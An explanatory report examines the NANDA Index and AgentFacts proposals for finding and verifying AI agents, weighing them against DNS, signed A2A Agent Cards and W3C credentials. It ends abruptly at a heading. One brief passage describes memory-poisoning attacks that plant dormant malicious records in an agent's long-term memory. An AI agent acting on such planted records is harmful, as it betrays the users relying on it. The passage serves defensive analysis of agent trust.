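# The NANDA Index and Verified AgentFacts: Ramesh Raskar's proposal for finding and checking AI agents

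## What DNS does, and why the paper wants something more for AI agents

The NANDA Index is a proposed public directory that would let one AI agent find another and check who vouches for it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling tools and other programs on the way. Ramesh Raskar, an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab, published the design in July 2025 with 17 co-authors from MIT, Akamai, Cisco, Dell and other organisations on arXiv, an open repository for research papers. The paper, *Beyond DNS*, describes the components, record formats and lookup paths for a system that companies, cloud providers or public bodies could run. NANDA stands for Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture, a project that Raskar directs. Outside sponsors help to fund it, at $50,000 for each research theme according to MIT Media Lab's *Nanda* page.

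Raskar wants the index to be open because he expects that otherwise a handful of companies will control agents. According to Walsh's July 2026 MIT Sloan article, *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, he thinks "nine out of 10 paths" lead to that outcome and the window for avoiding it "is closing soon". He wants agents to develop like the World Wide Web, whose shared protocols no single company controls, rather than like the phone market, where iOS and Android remain incompatible.

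### How a lookup works today

The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the distributed system that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. A lookup runs like this:

1. A program hands the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names on behalf of many users. Internet providers run resolvers for their customers, and companies such as Cloudflare run public ones.
2. If the resolver has recently answered the same question, it returns its stored copy and the lookup ends.
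3. If it has no copy, it works down a hierarchy. A root server directs it to the servers for .org, and those direct it to the authoritative server for example.org, where the owner of the domain (or a hosting company acting for the owner) keeps the records.
4. The authoritative server returns the address together with a TTL, or time to live: the number of seconds for which the resolver may reuse the answer.
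5. The resolver passes the address on, keeps a copy and counts the TTL down. At zero it has to ask the authoritative server again.

DNS answers most queries from stored copies. In *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*, Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, had stored answers for more than 80% of the queries it received. DNS also divides responsibility for records. When the owner of example.org moves a server to a new address, the owner edits a record on the authoritative server, and the central registry for .org doesn't need to change anything.

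A program can use an address to connect, but the address doesn't identify who is at the other end. The web uses digital signatures for that. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the private key and a document to compute a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits that exact document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the document is true.

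A web certificate is a document of this sort, in which a certificate authority (a company or non-profit that browsers trust) ties a public key to a domain name. Before signing, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, typically by asking them to place a particular file on the site or record in its DNS. Some certificates also name a legally registered organisation, but the basic kind proves only control of the domain, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it.

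Some conventions for AI agents already build on DNS. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes an Agent Card at a standard web address. The card is a small file that lists the agent's skills and the address where it accepts requests. To fetch the card, a program looks up the domain in DNS, checks the site's certificate and downloads the file. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives AI models a common way to connect to tools and data.

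### Five complaints

Raskar and his co-authors find this arrangement wanting in five respects:

- Agents will start, stop and change so often that the updates will overwhelm DNS.
- A certificate says nothing about the code an agent runs or about how the agent behaves.
- Looking an agent up reveals who is asking.
- DNS assumes fixed addresses, while agents move between machines.
- There is no audit log from which a court or an insurer could work out who is liable when an agent causes harm.

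Their remedy has two parts: a short signed record in the index, called AgentAddr, and a longer signed document kept elsewhere, called AgentFacts.

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) make the fuller argument in a companion paper, *Upgrade or Switch*. They argue that an agent will have to find, assess and negotiate with strangers in milliseconds, and that it must be able to withdraw at once any privileges it lends to a helper. They consider upgrading the existing system, replacing it with a purpose-built one, and combining the two, which is what they expect to happen. An upgrade could include new types of DNS record and DNS Push, an extension that lets a server send changes to subscribers instead of waiting for them to ask. They estimate that the upgrade would take 12 to 18 months and the replacement three to five years. Their target for the upgraded DNS is for a change to reach the whole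 world in under one second, so even by their own account, an upgrade might fix DNS's slow updates.

### Load and the "trillions" of agents

*Beyond DNS* puts the current load at 10 billion DNS lookups a day for 300 million addresses. Operators report far more traffic. According to Belson and colleagues, Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 alone handles an average of 1.9 trillion queries a day, 190 times the paper's figure for the whole internet. Verisign, which runs the registries for .com and .net, counts nearly 600 billion transactions a day at its authoritative servers. The figure of 300 million addresses is closer, if it means registered domains. Verisign reported 401.6 million of those at the end of June 2026 (*DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations*, 2026).

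These are mostly reads, and the complaint is about writes, so the error does not settle the question. But correcting it removes the impression that DNS was built for a modest load and is close to its limit. Writes are also harder to add up than the complaint implies, because they are spread across millions of separate authoritative servers. A company that launches ten thousand agents under its own domain creates ten thousand records on its own server and none at the .com registry. It is fair to ask whether the company's DNS host can keep up with changes every few seconds, but that is a much smaller question than whether DNS as a whole can.

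The remaining argument is about growth. *Beyond DNS* refers to "billions to trillions" of agents, but the trillions are a projection. A trillion agents would mean about 2,500 for every domain name now registered. Asked in effect when this would happen, Raskar suggested ten years, five or two, and then, Walsh reports, said, "I don't know, but that's where it's going." It is reasonable to design for agents that don't exist yet, but the projection isn't evidence that today's system is failing. It also doesn't show how many of those agents would need a public name, since a helper that runs for three seconds inside one company's network probably would not.

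### How long a change takes

The abstract of *Upgrade or Switch* contrasts DNS propagation of "24-48 hours" with the milliseconds that agents require. The figure is misleading because, in the body of the paper, Raskar and colleagues treat it as a worst case that occurs when some internet providers ignore short TTLs. They also acknowledge that updates can spread in seconds at large providers. The source they cite, *DNS Propagation* (2024), is an explainer from DigiCert, a DNS hosting business. It attributes the delay to the TTL, says few resolvers disregard TTLs shorter than 24 hours, and calls a 48-hour wait rare.

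As *DNS "propagation" is actually caches expiring* (2021) explains, a change to a DNS record takes effect as old cached copies expire. The word "propagation" wrongly suggests that the new record spreads gradually across the internet. A resolver that follows the rules can serve an outdated address for at most the TTL that came with it, which is a day if the owner set 86,400 seconds and a minute if the owner set 60. An owner who plans a move lowers the TTL in advance, waits for the old TTL to run out, and then changes the address.

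Short TTLs are common. More than 80% of the address answers that Belson and colleagues examined had TTLs below five minutes. Akamai, whose staff helped write *Beyond DNS*, uses 20 seconds for the content delivery network studied in *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025), which found few cases of a resolver returning a longer TTL than it should have. Violations are still frequent enough that Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues set out to measure them in *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild* (2023), and registrars still warn customers to allow up to 48 hours for changes to take effect. Even a few slow resolvers matter for an agent that everyone has to be able to reach.

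However, DigiCert's *What does DNS propagation mean?* gives 30 seconds as the lowest TTL that many resolvers recognise. New names can also be delayed, because a resolver that asks for a name before it exists may store the absence and keep reporting it after the owner has created the name. This could be a problem for agents that are started on demand and contacted moments later. The fair comparison is therefore between tens of seconds for DNS and the milliseconds that agents may require. Raskar and colleagues list 5, 50 and 500 milliseconds as possible requirements for finding and authenticating an agent, but say that nobody has yet measured where the threshold lies.

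### Moving agents, private lookups and audit logs

The complaint about fixed addresses is the weakest of the five. DNS exists so that a name can stay the same while the address behind it changes, and content delivery networks routinely use it to steer traffic from one machine to another. *Upgrade or Switch* estimates that giving each of a trillion agents its own address under IPv4, the older numbering scheme, would cost $400 billion a month, at about $0.40 per address. But the same paper notes elsewhere that one address can serve many sites and services, so agents don't each need their own.

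A better version of the point is that an agent hosted at a path or subdomain of a platform has a name the platform controls, and loses that name if it leaves. An owner with a domain can keep the name when changing hosts. Many people have no domain, and Raskar's emphasis has shifted to them. In a July 2026 draft, *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors*, Raskar, Sharaf and Chari (2026) concede that discovery through DNS "works well for enterprises" with the infrastructure to run it.

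The paper's premise about privacy is largely right. In Cloudflare's analysis of one week in February 2025, about 89% of queries to its 1.1.1.1 resolver were unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could read them, although the count excluded encrypted traffic from Mozilla and some other large platforms. DNS queries can be encrypted to hide them from the network, and a variant called Oblivious DNS over HTTPS adds a relay that hides the sender's address from the resolver. Neither protects the next step, in which a program normally fetches an Agent Card from the agent's own server and exposes its address to that server. An agent comparing suppliers, for example, would reveal its interest to each of them. Changing the naming system alone would not prevent this, because the leak occurs when the program fetches the description.

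The paper is also right that DNS has no audit log, meaning a shared record of what a name pointed to in the past and who relied on it. The web has a precedent in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue, but *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) notes that these logs disclose private subdomains. Raskar and his co-authors want both a log detailed enough to settle liability and a lookup that hides who is asking, and these goals are in tension. A directory's log would also record only how an agent was found, so an investigator would need records from whoever ran the agent to learn what it did next.

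### What a certificate leaves out

The paper's strongest complaint is about certificates. The certificate for example.org stays valid when the owner swaps the model behind an agent or gives the agent access to a payment system, or when an intruder alters its instructions without the owner noticing. Certificates were never meant to cover such changes. An Agent Card can list the agent's skills, but the agent's operator writes it, so a client that trusts the card is trusting the operator.

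Revocation is another weakness. An authority can now issue a certificate in under a minute, but revoking one has long been difficult. The lists of revoked certificates grow with every revocation, which makes them harder to send to browsers, and *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* faults browser makers for often putting efficiency ahead of security when they handle revocation. If very large numbers of agents carried their own certificates, the lists would grow accordingly.

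This calls for a further statement about the agent, signed by someone who has examined it, with a quick way to withdraw the signature. This need is a stronger argument for AgentFacts than for a new index, because an owner could publish such a statement under an ordinary domain, next to the Agent Card.

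## The index: a short signed record that points to each agent

An owner can publish AgentFacts without a new directory, so the index needs a separate justification. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) bases it on how often different information about an agent changes. An agent may move to a new machine every few minutes and gain a new skill every few weeks, while its name and the place where its owner publishes its description change far less often. The index holds only this stable information. Everything else goes into AgentFacts, which the owner can host on a server of their choice and edit without writing to the index.

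### What a record contains

A lookup returns an AgentAddr record. The paper's example is a translation agent on Salesforce's systems:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | "nanda:" and a 34-character code | Identifies the agent to software |
| Name | agent:Company:TranslationAssistant | Identifies the agent to people |
| Main AgentFacts address | A page on Salesforce's domain | Leads to the description on the agent's own host |
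| Private AgentFacts address (optional) | A page on a third party's domain | Leads to the description without contacting the agent's host |
| Routing service (optional) | Another address at Salesforce | Picks a live endpoint for each request |
| TTL | 3,600 seconds | Limits how long a client may reuse the record |
| Signature | A placeholder | Lets a client detect tampering |

The field list does not include an endpoint, the network address where an agent accepts requests. This causes a difficulty described below.

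The index signs each record with Ed25519, a common signature method, so a client can accept a copy from a cache or another client and still check that nobody has altered it. The index operator, not the agent's owner, holds the signing key. A dishonest operator, or someone who stole the key, could sign a record that sends clients to a different AgentFacts document. Clients would then have only the signatures on AgentFacts itself to protect them.

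### From a name to a connection

Suppose a travel-booking agent needs a translator and already has the translation agent's name. The full lookup runs as follows:

1. The booking agent sends the name to the index, unless it still holds an unexpired copy of the record.
2. The index returns the AgentAddr record. The booking agent checks the signature and may keep the record for an hour.
3. It downloads AgentFacts from the main address and checks who has vouched for the translator's claims.
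4. It chooses an endpoint from the list in AgentFacts.
5. It connects and shows that it has permission to use the translator, for example with an access token.

From then on the two agents communicate directly, and the index plays no part until the session expires.

Endpoints have their own cache times, which depend on how often the endpoints change. A client may reuse a static endpoint for 1 to 6 hours. It may reuse a rotating endpoint, which is meant for machines that restart or move often, for 5 to 15 minutes. An address from a routing service lasts 30 to 60 seconds.

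These times are hard to reconcile with the paper's promise to switch clients away from a failed machine in under a second. A client that stored a rotating endpoint a minute ago would not normally request it again for several minutes, even if the machine has just failed. It could try another endpoint on the list, or use a routing service that redirects each new request. If the whole list is out of date, the client has to detect the failure and download AgentFacts again. Raskar and colleagues rate this part of their design as only partly specified. The index record has the same limitation. With a TTL of one hour, a change to the record can take an hour to reach every client, as with a DNS record that has the same TTL.

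### Shorter and longer routes

The paper also describes a direct route from the name to the record to the endpoint, for clients that want to connect without reading AgentFacts. But the record has no endpoint field, and the paper states elsewhere that the index does not return endpoints. The paper later allows for a record that includes an endpoint, and it lists as an open question whether a client must always read AgentFacts first. As published, the direct route works only for an agent with a routing service.

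The routing service suits agents that move every few seconds. The client takes the service's address from the index record and sends its request there. The service supplies a temporary endpoint or forwards the request, based on where the request comes from, how busy each machine is and which skill the client needs. The client avoids a download but also skips the evidence in AgentFacts unless its own rules require a check. The service also becomes a point of failure. Raskar and colleagues require it to declare a fallback, such as a static endpoint, but list the choice of fallback as an open question.

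For an agent inside a company, the index may hold only a pointer to the company's registry. The client queries that registry for the agent, and the company decides whether to return AgentFacts, an endpoint or nothing, so a customer and a stranger can get different answers.

As the previous section explained, fetching an agent's description can reveal the requester to the agent's host. The private route avoids this by having the client use the private address to download AgentFacts from a third party. An agent comparing ten suppliers could read their descriptions this way without any of them learning of its interest. It would still reveal itself when it connected to one of them, unless it used a proxy.

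The private route protects requesters less than the paper intends, since one of its aims is to hide them from a malicious index operator. The route starts with the same index lookup as the others, so the operator still receives the name and, unless an intermediary hides it, the requester's network address. The third-party host can also record who downloads what. A shared cache would help, because the operator would see the cache's address instead of each user's. Raskar and colleagues also suggest relays like those of Tor, a network that passes traffic through several servers to hide its origin. They estimate that privacy adds 30 to 60 milliseconds to a lookup, but give no measurement.

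The paper suggests that owners could keep AgentFacts on IPFS, a file-sharing network that derives a file's address from its contents. This conflicts with the idea of a stable index, because every edit to a file produces a new address and the owner would have to update the index record each time. To avoid this, owners would need an additional service that gives the file a fixed name, but the paper doesn't describe one.

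### A quilt of registries

Raskar and colleagues call the index a "quilt" because it joins registries that different organisations run. An agent's owner can register with the index directly or manage the registration elsewhere and have the index point there. Their examples of the second option include decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a W3C standard for identifiers that an owner can control with a cryptographic key instead of renting from a central registrar.

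| Who registers | Example name | What the index provides |
|---|---|---|
| A person or unaffiliated business | @agentx | A direct entry for the agent |
| A government | @japan:shop | A direct entry under a national name |
| A company that hides its agents | @company | A pointer to the company's registry |
| A company that exposes an agent | @company:shop | An entry for the agent, at an address the company manages |
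| A DID-based marketplace that hides its agents | @DID:company | A pointer to the marketplace |
| A DID-based marketplace that exposes an agent | @DID:company:agent | An entry for the agent, with a DID the company manages |

This arrangement gives large companies a reason to take part, since they do not have to hand their customer-facing agents to an outside directory. The paper acknowledges that the index therefore has poorer information about the agents that companies control most tightly. If most commercial agents sit behind entries like @company, the index becomes mainly a list of companies. The 2026 redesign in *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* goes further in this direction by having the index pass each requester to whichever discovery system holds the answer.

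The quilt also needs rules for who gets which name. Delta the airline and Delta the tap maker could both reasonably ask for @delta. Raskar and colleagues leave dispute resolution to future work.

### Names without a grammar, and an index without search

In January 2026 an independent researcher objected that the NANDA Index has no published grammar for names and no rules for deciding when two spellings mean the same agent (Rodriguez, 2026, *Agent Identity URI Scheme*). In the NANDA paper's own example, the translation agent is agent:Company:TranslationAssistant in the sample index record but urn:agent:salesforce:TranslationAssistant in the sample AgentFacts. A person can guess that these are the same agent, but software that compares the two strings will treat them as different.

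*NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues, August 2025), a follow-up from Raskar's group, proposes names that begin with an ordinary domain name and work down through departments to the agent. This would reuse the existing system for registering domains and issuing certificates. The paper lists several ways to write the names, with colons, slashes or an @ sign, but does not choose one.

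Rodriguez also points out that nobody can search the index by ability. A client can look up @company:shop but can't search for "an agent that approves invoices", because abilities appear only in AgentFacts. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that the short record limits search. Yet a companion paper on business uses, *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025), describes a website for browsing agents and a filtered search through the index's programming interface. A school's software could ask for agents with a "kid-safe" certificate and exclude those that produce political content. That search requires the index, or something attached to it, to hold certificates, reputation scores and content labels, the kind of data the short record leaves out.

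A separate search engine could resolve the conflict by collecting AgentFacts documents and letting clients query them, much as web search engines work alongside DNS. But it would have to keep downloading those documents to stay current, which would bring back much of the load that the index avoids. It would also need a list of agents to start from, and *Beyond DNS* leaves open whether the index should allow automated collection.

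Rodriguez's alternative puts an agent's ability into its name, which consists of an organisation's domain, a path describing the ability, such as /workflow/approval/invoice, and a unique identifier. Computers in a shared network store each agent under its full path and every shorter version of it, so a search for /workflow/approval also finds the invoice agent. He tested the path format on 369 tools from five agent frameworks, and it could represent them all without giving any two the same path. In a simulation with 10,000 invented agents, every search returned exactly the right set, although he notes that this was expected because the same paths defined the correct answers.

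The scheme also has drawbacks. An agent that moves to a different path becomes a new agent with a new identifier, so it loses the link to its history. A search for /finance/approval misses an agent filed under /workflow/approval. Each search also covers only one organisation, so a client must pick an organisation before it can find out who offers a service. Rodriguez presents his names as complementary to the NANDA Index, and their grammar would be useful there even without his search method.

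### Do the numbers add up?

Raskar and colleagues limit a record to 120 bytes, though their example record is longer. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), a survey that Raskar co-wrote, repeats the limit. The calculations that follow are this report's own, based on figures from the papers.

At one byte per character, the values in the translation agent's record take about 236 bytes, not counting field names. An Ed25519 signature adds 64 bytes, for a total of about 300. The signature and the example's main AgentFacts address, which is 56 bytes, would together fill the 120-byte limit. The paper also shows a shorter record with only an identifier, a routing address, a TTL and a signature, but with an identifier like the translation agent's, it would still take about 144 bytes. Compression or shorter addresses might bring a record under the limit, but the paper doesn't show how.

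The overrun matters little for storage. A trillion records would need 120 terabytes at the 120-byte limit and 300 terabytes at the example's 300 bytes, before any backup copies. A large cloud provider could easily store either amount.

Updates are the harder problem. Raskar and colleagues consider a load of 10 billion updates an hour, or about 2.8 million a second. They want each shard (a server or group of servers responsible for one part of the index) to handle 10,000 updates a second, so the full load would take about 280 shards. But they estimate that moving changeable details into AgentFacts reduces updates to the index by a factor of 10,000. That would leave about 280 updates a second, which one shard could handle easily.

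The factor of 10,000 is an assumption. It would be right for an agent that changes its endpoint every five minutes and its index record about every five weeks, but not for agents that last less than five weeks, because registering an agent is itself a write to the index. If a trillion agents each lasted one day and needed a public entry, the index would receive about 11.6 million registrations a second, four times the load that the design is meant to avoid. Temporary agents would therefore have to stay out of the public index, perhaps behind a company's entry. The quilt permits this, but the paper gives no rule for which agents should register.

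### What the team specified, built and measured

The abstract of *Beyond DNS* announces an update protocol based on conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which let copies of the same data change independently and merge later without conflict. If one copy of a list gains an endpoint in Tokyo while another gains one in Paris, the merged list contains both. This would help an index with many operators, since each could accept changes without waiting for the others.

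The body of the paper specifies no such protocol and never mentions CRDTs again. The omission matters because CRDTs have difficulty with names. If two operators register @agentx to different people at the same moment, a merge can keep both entries, which leaves the name ambiguous, or apply a rule that discards one, which takes the name away from someone who may already be using it. To guarantee a single owner from the start, the operators have to coordinate before they accept a registration, or divide the names among themselves as DNS does. Endpoints would be easier to merge, but the design has moved them out of the index.

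The abstract also mentions prototypes of the routing service, which the paper calls an adaptive resolver. The body explains what the service should do and which kinds of software could run it, but doesn't describe a prototype or report any measurements. In Zinky and colleagues' extension of the architecture, a client sends its location and other details along with the agent's name, and a chain of name servers modelled on DNS finds the server responsible for that agent. That server returns an address suited to the client. If the agents first need to agree on cost, speed or security, brokers negotiate for them, using an algorithm "yet to be determined".

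This follow-up contains no measurements either. Zinky and colleagues call their requirements "purely speculative" and say that a reference implementation is essential to test the architecture. They also warn that a cache can reuse a tailored answer only for clients in the same or overlapping circumstances. The more closely the service tailors its answers, the more requests it will have to handle itself.

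The MIT Media Lab's Project NANDA has working registry software. Its public code page lists an index service that registers agents and matches clients to them. The *NANDA Index* code is written in Python, stores its data in MongoDB, a general-purpose database, and includes adapters for other registries. The basic idea of a registry that connects to others has therefore been implemented, but the code is not evidence of speed or capacity at the scale described in the paper.

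The closest measurement is of a related system. *Data Facts* (Gao, Gorskikh and colleagues, 2026), which Raskar co-wrote, extends AgentFacts with a pointer to a dataset's description. It compares a program that already had the dataset's address with one that first had to query a registry and follow the pointer. The direct download took 0.12 to 0.13 seconds and the longer route took 0.38 to 0.40 seconds, so each of the two extra steps added roughly 130 milliseconds.

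A *Beyond DNS* lookup that reads AgentFacts also has two steps before the client contacts the agent, and under similar conditions it would take about a quarter of a second. That is within the paper's one-second target but far above the 5 and 50 milliseconds that *Upgrade or Switch* lists as possible requirements. Caching would remove most of the delay for agents that a client contacts often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the overhead does not grow with the number of queries, but they tested only 50 and 200 simulated queries, too few to support that conclusion for a global index. They did not test AgentAddr records or frequent updates.

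*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports load tests in which a prototype of a competing design handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 queries a second without a noticeable slowdown. The NANDA target of 10,000 updates a second per shard therefore looks realistic, although a test of a different system can't confirm it.

*The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026) describes NandaTown, a simulator from Raskar's group for testing agent networks before anyone depends on them. It divides a network into twelve layers, including the registry, and lets a researcher replace any of them. NandaTown appears to be the later name of NEST, which has the same layers and a shared contributor. NEST can run more than 10,000 scripted agents, and it can drop 5% of their messages, split the network in two or make some agents send garbled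 data. It then checks the record of the run for errors such as a vote counted twice.

A researcher could use the simulator to test the missing update protocol. They could split an index into two groups of servers, register the same name to a different owner in each, then reconnect the groups and see which owner keeps the name. But the simulator's default settings can't show how fast the index would be. Messages arrive with zero delay, so the simulated clock stays at zero, and the default registry is a table in one computer's memory. A researcher can add delays, but the results would depend on the delays they chose. To measure actual lookup times, someone would have to run the index on separate machines across a real network.

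## AgentFacts: how an agent's claims are signed, checked and revoked

The index record leads a client to the agent's AgentFacts document. Raskar and colleagues print a full sample for the Salesforce translation agent, as an illustration of the format:

| Part | Contents of the sample |
|---|---|
| Identity | Identifier, name, version number and a link to documentation |
| Jurisdiction | "USA", the country whose rules cover the agent |
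| Provider | Salesforce, with its web address and a DID |
| Endpoints | One fixed address and a routing service |
| Capabilities | Text and audio, live streaming, two ways to log in |
| Skills | Translation within 300 milliseconds; summaries of up to 2,048 tokens (short units of text) |
| Audit results | A performance score of 4.8, 99.93% availability over 90 days, the date of the last audit and a link to the evidence |
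| Telemetry | Measured response time, traffic and error rate |
| Certification | Level "verified", issued by Salesforce, valid from 15 March 2025 to 15 March 2026 |

A program choosing between two translators could use much of this. Other entries are harder to interpret. The score of 4.8 has no scale. The auditor appears only as "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", with no key or web address to identify it. The translation skill is advertised as covering more than 25 languages, but the list of supported languages has six.

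The link to the audit evidence is better designed because it points to IPFS, where an altered report would have a different address.

### How it differs from an Agent Card

The paper justifies a new format by comparing it with A2A's Agent Card. The comparison describes the cards of mid-2025:

| | Agent Card | AgentFacts |
|---|---|---|
| How a client gets it | One download from the agent's site | An index lookup, then a download |
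| Endpoints | No stated cache time | A cache time for each type of endpoint |
| Claims | Written by the operator and unsigned | Signed, with room for outside audits |
| Private lookup | None | Optional copy on a third party's server |
| Revocation | None listed | Status list, in under a second |
| Size | 0.3 to 1 KB | 1 to 3 KB |
| Best use | Stable services in one marketplace | Agents that move often or need stronger privacy or safety checks |

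The row on claims is now out of date. A2A added signed cards in March 2026 with version 1.0, its first stable specification, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. According to the foundation's guide to the protocol, a client checks a card by first putting it into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and no stray spaces, so that harmless differences in layout don't break the signature. It then fetches the signer's public key from an address given with the signature and uses the key to check the signature. A forger could give the address of their own key, so the client also needs a rule about which keys it accepts.

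Signing is optional. In AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, developers must turn on the server's signing and the client's checking separately. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that someone who can alter an unsigned card could redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) adds that a client that checks signatures still needs its own policy on which issuers to accept and what to do when a key or card is revoked.

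Signed cards narrow the gap between A2A and AgentFacts. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents them as a way to verify identity, but the skills listed on a signed card are still the operator's own claims. The remaining advantage of AgentFacts is that it can include other people's findings about the agent and allows those findings to be withdrawn. Raskar and colleagues suggest that an A2A operator could embed an existing card in AgentFacts to gain these features without changing how the agent runs.

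### From a signed claim to a decision

AgentFacts relies on verifiable credentials, which are claims signed in a standard format from the W3C, the web's main standards body. Version 2.0 of the format became an official standard in May 2025, as Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported. Suppose a laboratory has tested the translation agent on medical texts, and a hospital is considering using it:

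1. The laboratory writes down its finding, names the agent, adds an expiry date and signs the claim with its private key.
2. The agent's owner includes the signed claim in AgentFacts.
3. The hospital's software downloads AgentFacts and checks the signature with the laboratory's public key.
4. It checks that the claim has not expired and that the laboratory has not revoked it.
5. It applies the hospital's policy on whether to accept this laboratory's word about medical translation.

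The last step requires a judgement about the laboratory that a signature cannot provide. The paper proposes dividing issuers into trust zones. A company, an industry or a region runs its own zone and decides who may issue credentials there, what the credentials cover and how to revoke them. An authority can link its zone to another by signing the other authority's key, which is called cross-signing. A Japanese hospital that trusts only its national health authority could then accept an American laboratory's test if the Japanese authority had signed the key of the American authority that approved the laboratory.

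With cross-signing, the hospital does not have to review every foreign laboratory, but it must rely on the other zone to admit laboratories carefully. The paper sets no minimum standard for a zone that others agree to recognise.

Clients can add stricter rules, such as accepting only issuers on their own approved list or requiring at least two independent audits. Software can easily count two signatures, but the signatures don't show whether the auditors share an owner or whether one relied on the other's report. The paper also lets one organisation endorse a capability that another has certified, so a client that counted the endorsement as an audit would count the same examination twice.

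The sample would fail a strict version of either rule. Salesforce both provides the agent and issues its certificate, and the document names only one auditor.

Raskar and colleagues also suggest judging issuers by "Trust Reputation Scores", which they advise clients to recompute at each new session. They don't give a formula or say what data the scores would use, and they list the computation of trust scores as future work. Until someone defines the calculation, two clients could give the same issuer very different scores, with no way to tell which was right.

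The paper is also inconsistent about who signs AgentFacts as a whole. One passage requires an issuer authorised by NANDA or by an authority for the field. Another has agents sign their own documents, and a summary of the format allows an agent to certify itself through a DID. This matters because the signature covers the endpoint list. An outside auditor who signed the whole document would have to sign it again whenever an endpoint changed, which could be every few minutes for rotating endpoints. It would be simpler for the owner to sign the document and for auditors to sign separate claims inside it. The paper mentions credentials for individual claims, which suggests something like this, but the sample doesn't show it.

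### What a valid signature leaves open

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that a credential's verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Raskar and colleagues go further, writing that credentials ensure agents "cannot spoof skills". Credentials do prevent an agent's owner from forging a laboratory's certificate. But a careless or dishonest laboratory can sign a false finding, and an owner can sign an exaggeration. If Salesforce signed the sample as it stands, the signature would be equally valid for the promise of more than 25 languages and the list of six.

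A true finding can also go out of date, since the owner may replace the model the day after the audit. The paper's comparison with Agent Cards includes an SBOM hash, a short fingerprint of a program's list of components, which would give some protection against this. An auditor could record the hash of the version they tested, and a client could compare it with the one in AgentFacts. But the sample has no field for the hash, and a hash in a document doesn't prove that the remote server is running that software.

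An agent's behaviour can change even if its software doesn't. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes attacks that plant malicious records in an agent's long-term memory, where they stay until something triggers them. A credential issued before such an attack would still pass every check.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, the competing design with the load tests, also lists false claims of ability among its threats. However, its three levels of authentication all concern identity, so an agent that translates badly could still pass them. The basic level checks certificates, the enhanced level adds a public log of registrations, and the advanced level confirms through DNS that the key belongs to the domain.

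Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, find that many capability claims are "self declared, weakly verified, or disconnected from execution evidence". In their design, a verification process tests what an agent, tool or service is supposed to do, and a blockchain stores proof of the result. They also want to record the tasks each agent has completed. This evidence is closer to what a client needs than a signed description, because it ties the claim to something the agent did. But the blockchain only protects the result from later changes. The result's usefulness still depends on the test, and an agent that does well on ordinary tasks may behave differently when someone tries to manipulate it.

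### A key stolen at noon

When an auditor withdraws a finding or an intruder steals a key, clients need to know quickly. Raskar and colleagues propose that issuers publish lists of revoked credentials, and that credentials expire in less than five minutes unless the issuer renews them. They promise revocation in under a second from both methods, and in one passage they promise milliseconds.

Suppose an intruder takes over the translation agent's server at 12:00:00 and copies its private key. The issuer notices immediately, which is optimistic, and revokes the agent's credential at 12:00:01. What happens next depends on how each client checks:

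| Client's method | When it rejects the agent |
|---|---|
| Downloads the issuer's current status list at the start of each session | At its next session |
| Relies on five-minute credentials and checks no list | By about 12:05, if the issuer has stopped renewing them |
| Goes straight to the endpoint using a stored AgentAddr record | Never as a result of the revocation, because it doesn't read the credential |

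A client that checks the list can still be exposed for a long time. If it starts an hour-long session at 11:58, the intruder keeps the connection until 12:58 unless the client checks again during the session. A fresh index record would not help the client that skips AgentFacts either, unless the index operator had changed or removed the entry.

The five-minute method alone can't deliver revocation in under a second. It limits how long a stolen credential remains useful, to about two and a half minutes on average if thefts happen at random moments. That is much shorter than the life of a one-year certificate, but about 150 times the promised second.

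For the lists, the paper relies on a W3C standard, *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025). The issuer gives each credential a numbered position in a long row of ones and zeros. A zero means the credential is still valid, and a one means the issuer has revoked it. The issuer signs and publishes the whole row, and the client downloads it and looks up the position. An issuer can also use a list to suspend credentials. Suspension can be reversed, unlike revocation, so it would be useful when the issuer only suspects a theft.

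The standard doesn't require clients to check every second. An earlier draft, W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024), had a default cache time of five minutes and prohibited clients from using an older copy. The final version has no default. If the issuer sets a cache time, clients should try to refresh the list when it runs out, but an old copy can remain valid for longer. Manu Sporny, one of the editors, had requested the change in *TTL is mandatory 5 minute period if not specified* (msporny, 2024). He explained in the group's discussion that shops sometimes go offline for a week and still need to check credentials, while a trading floor might need updates within microseconds. An issuer of agent credentials could therefore ask for checks every second, but if it doesn't set a cache time, clients have no specified refresh time.

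### What a one-second limit would cost

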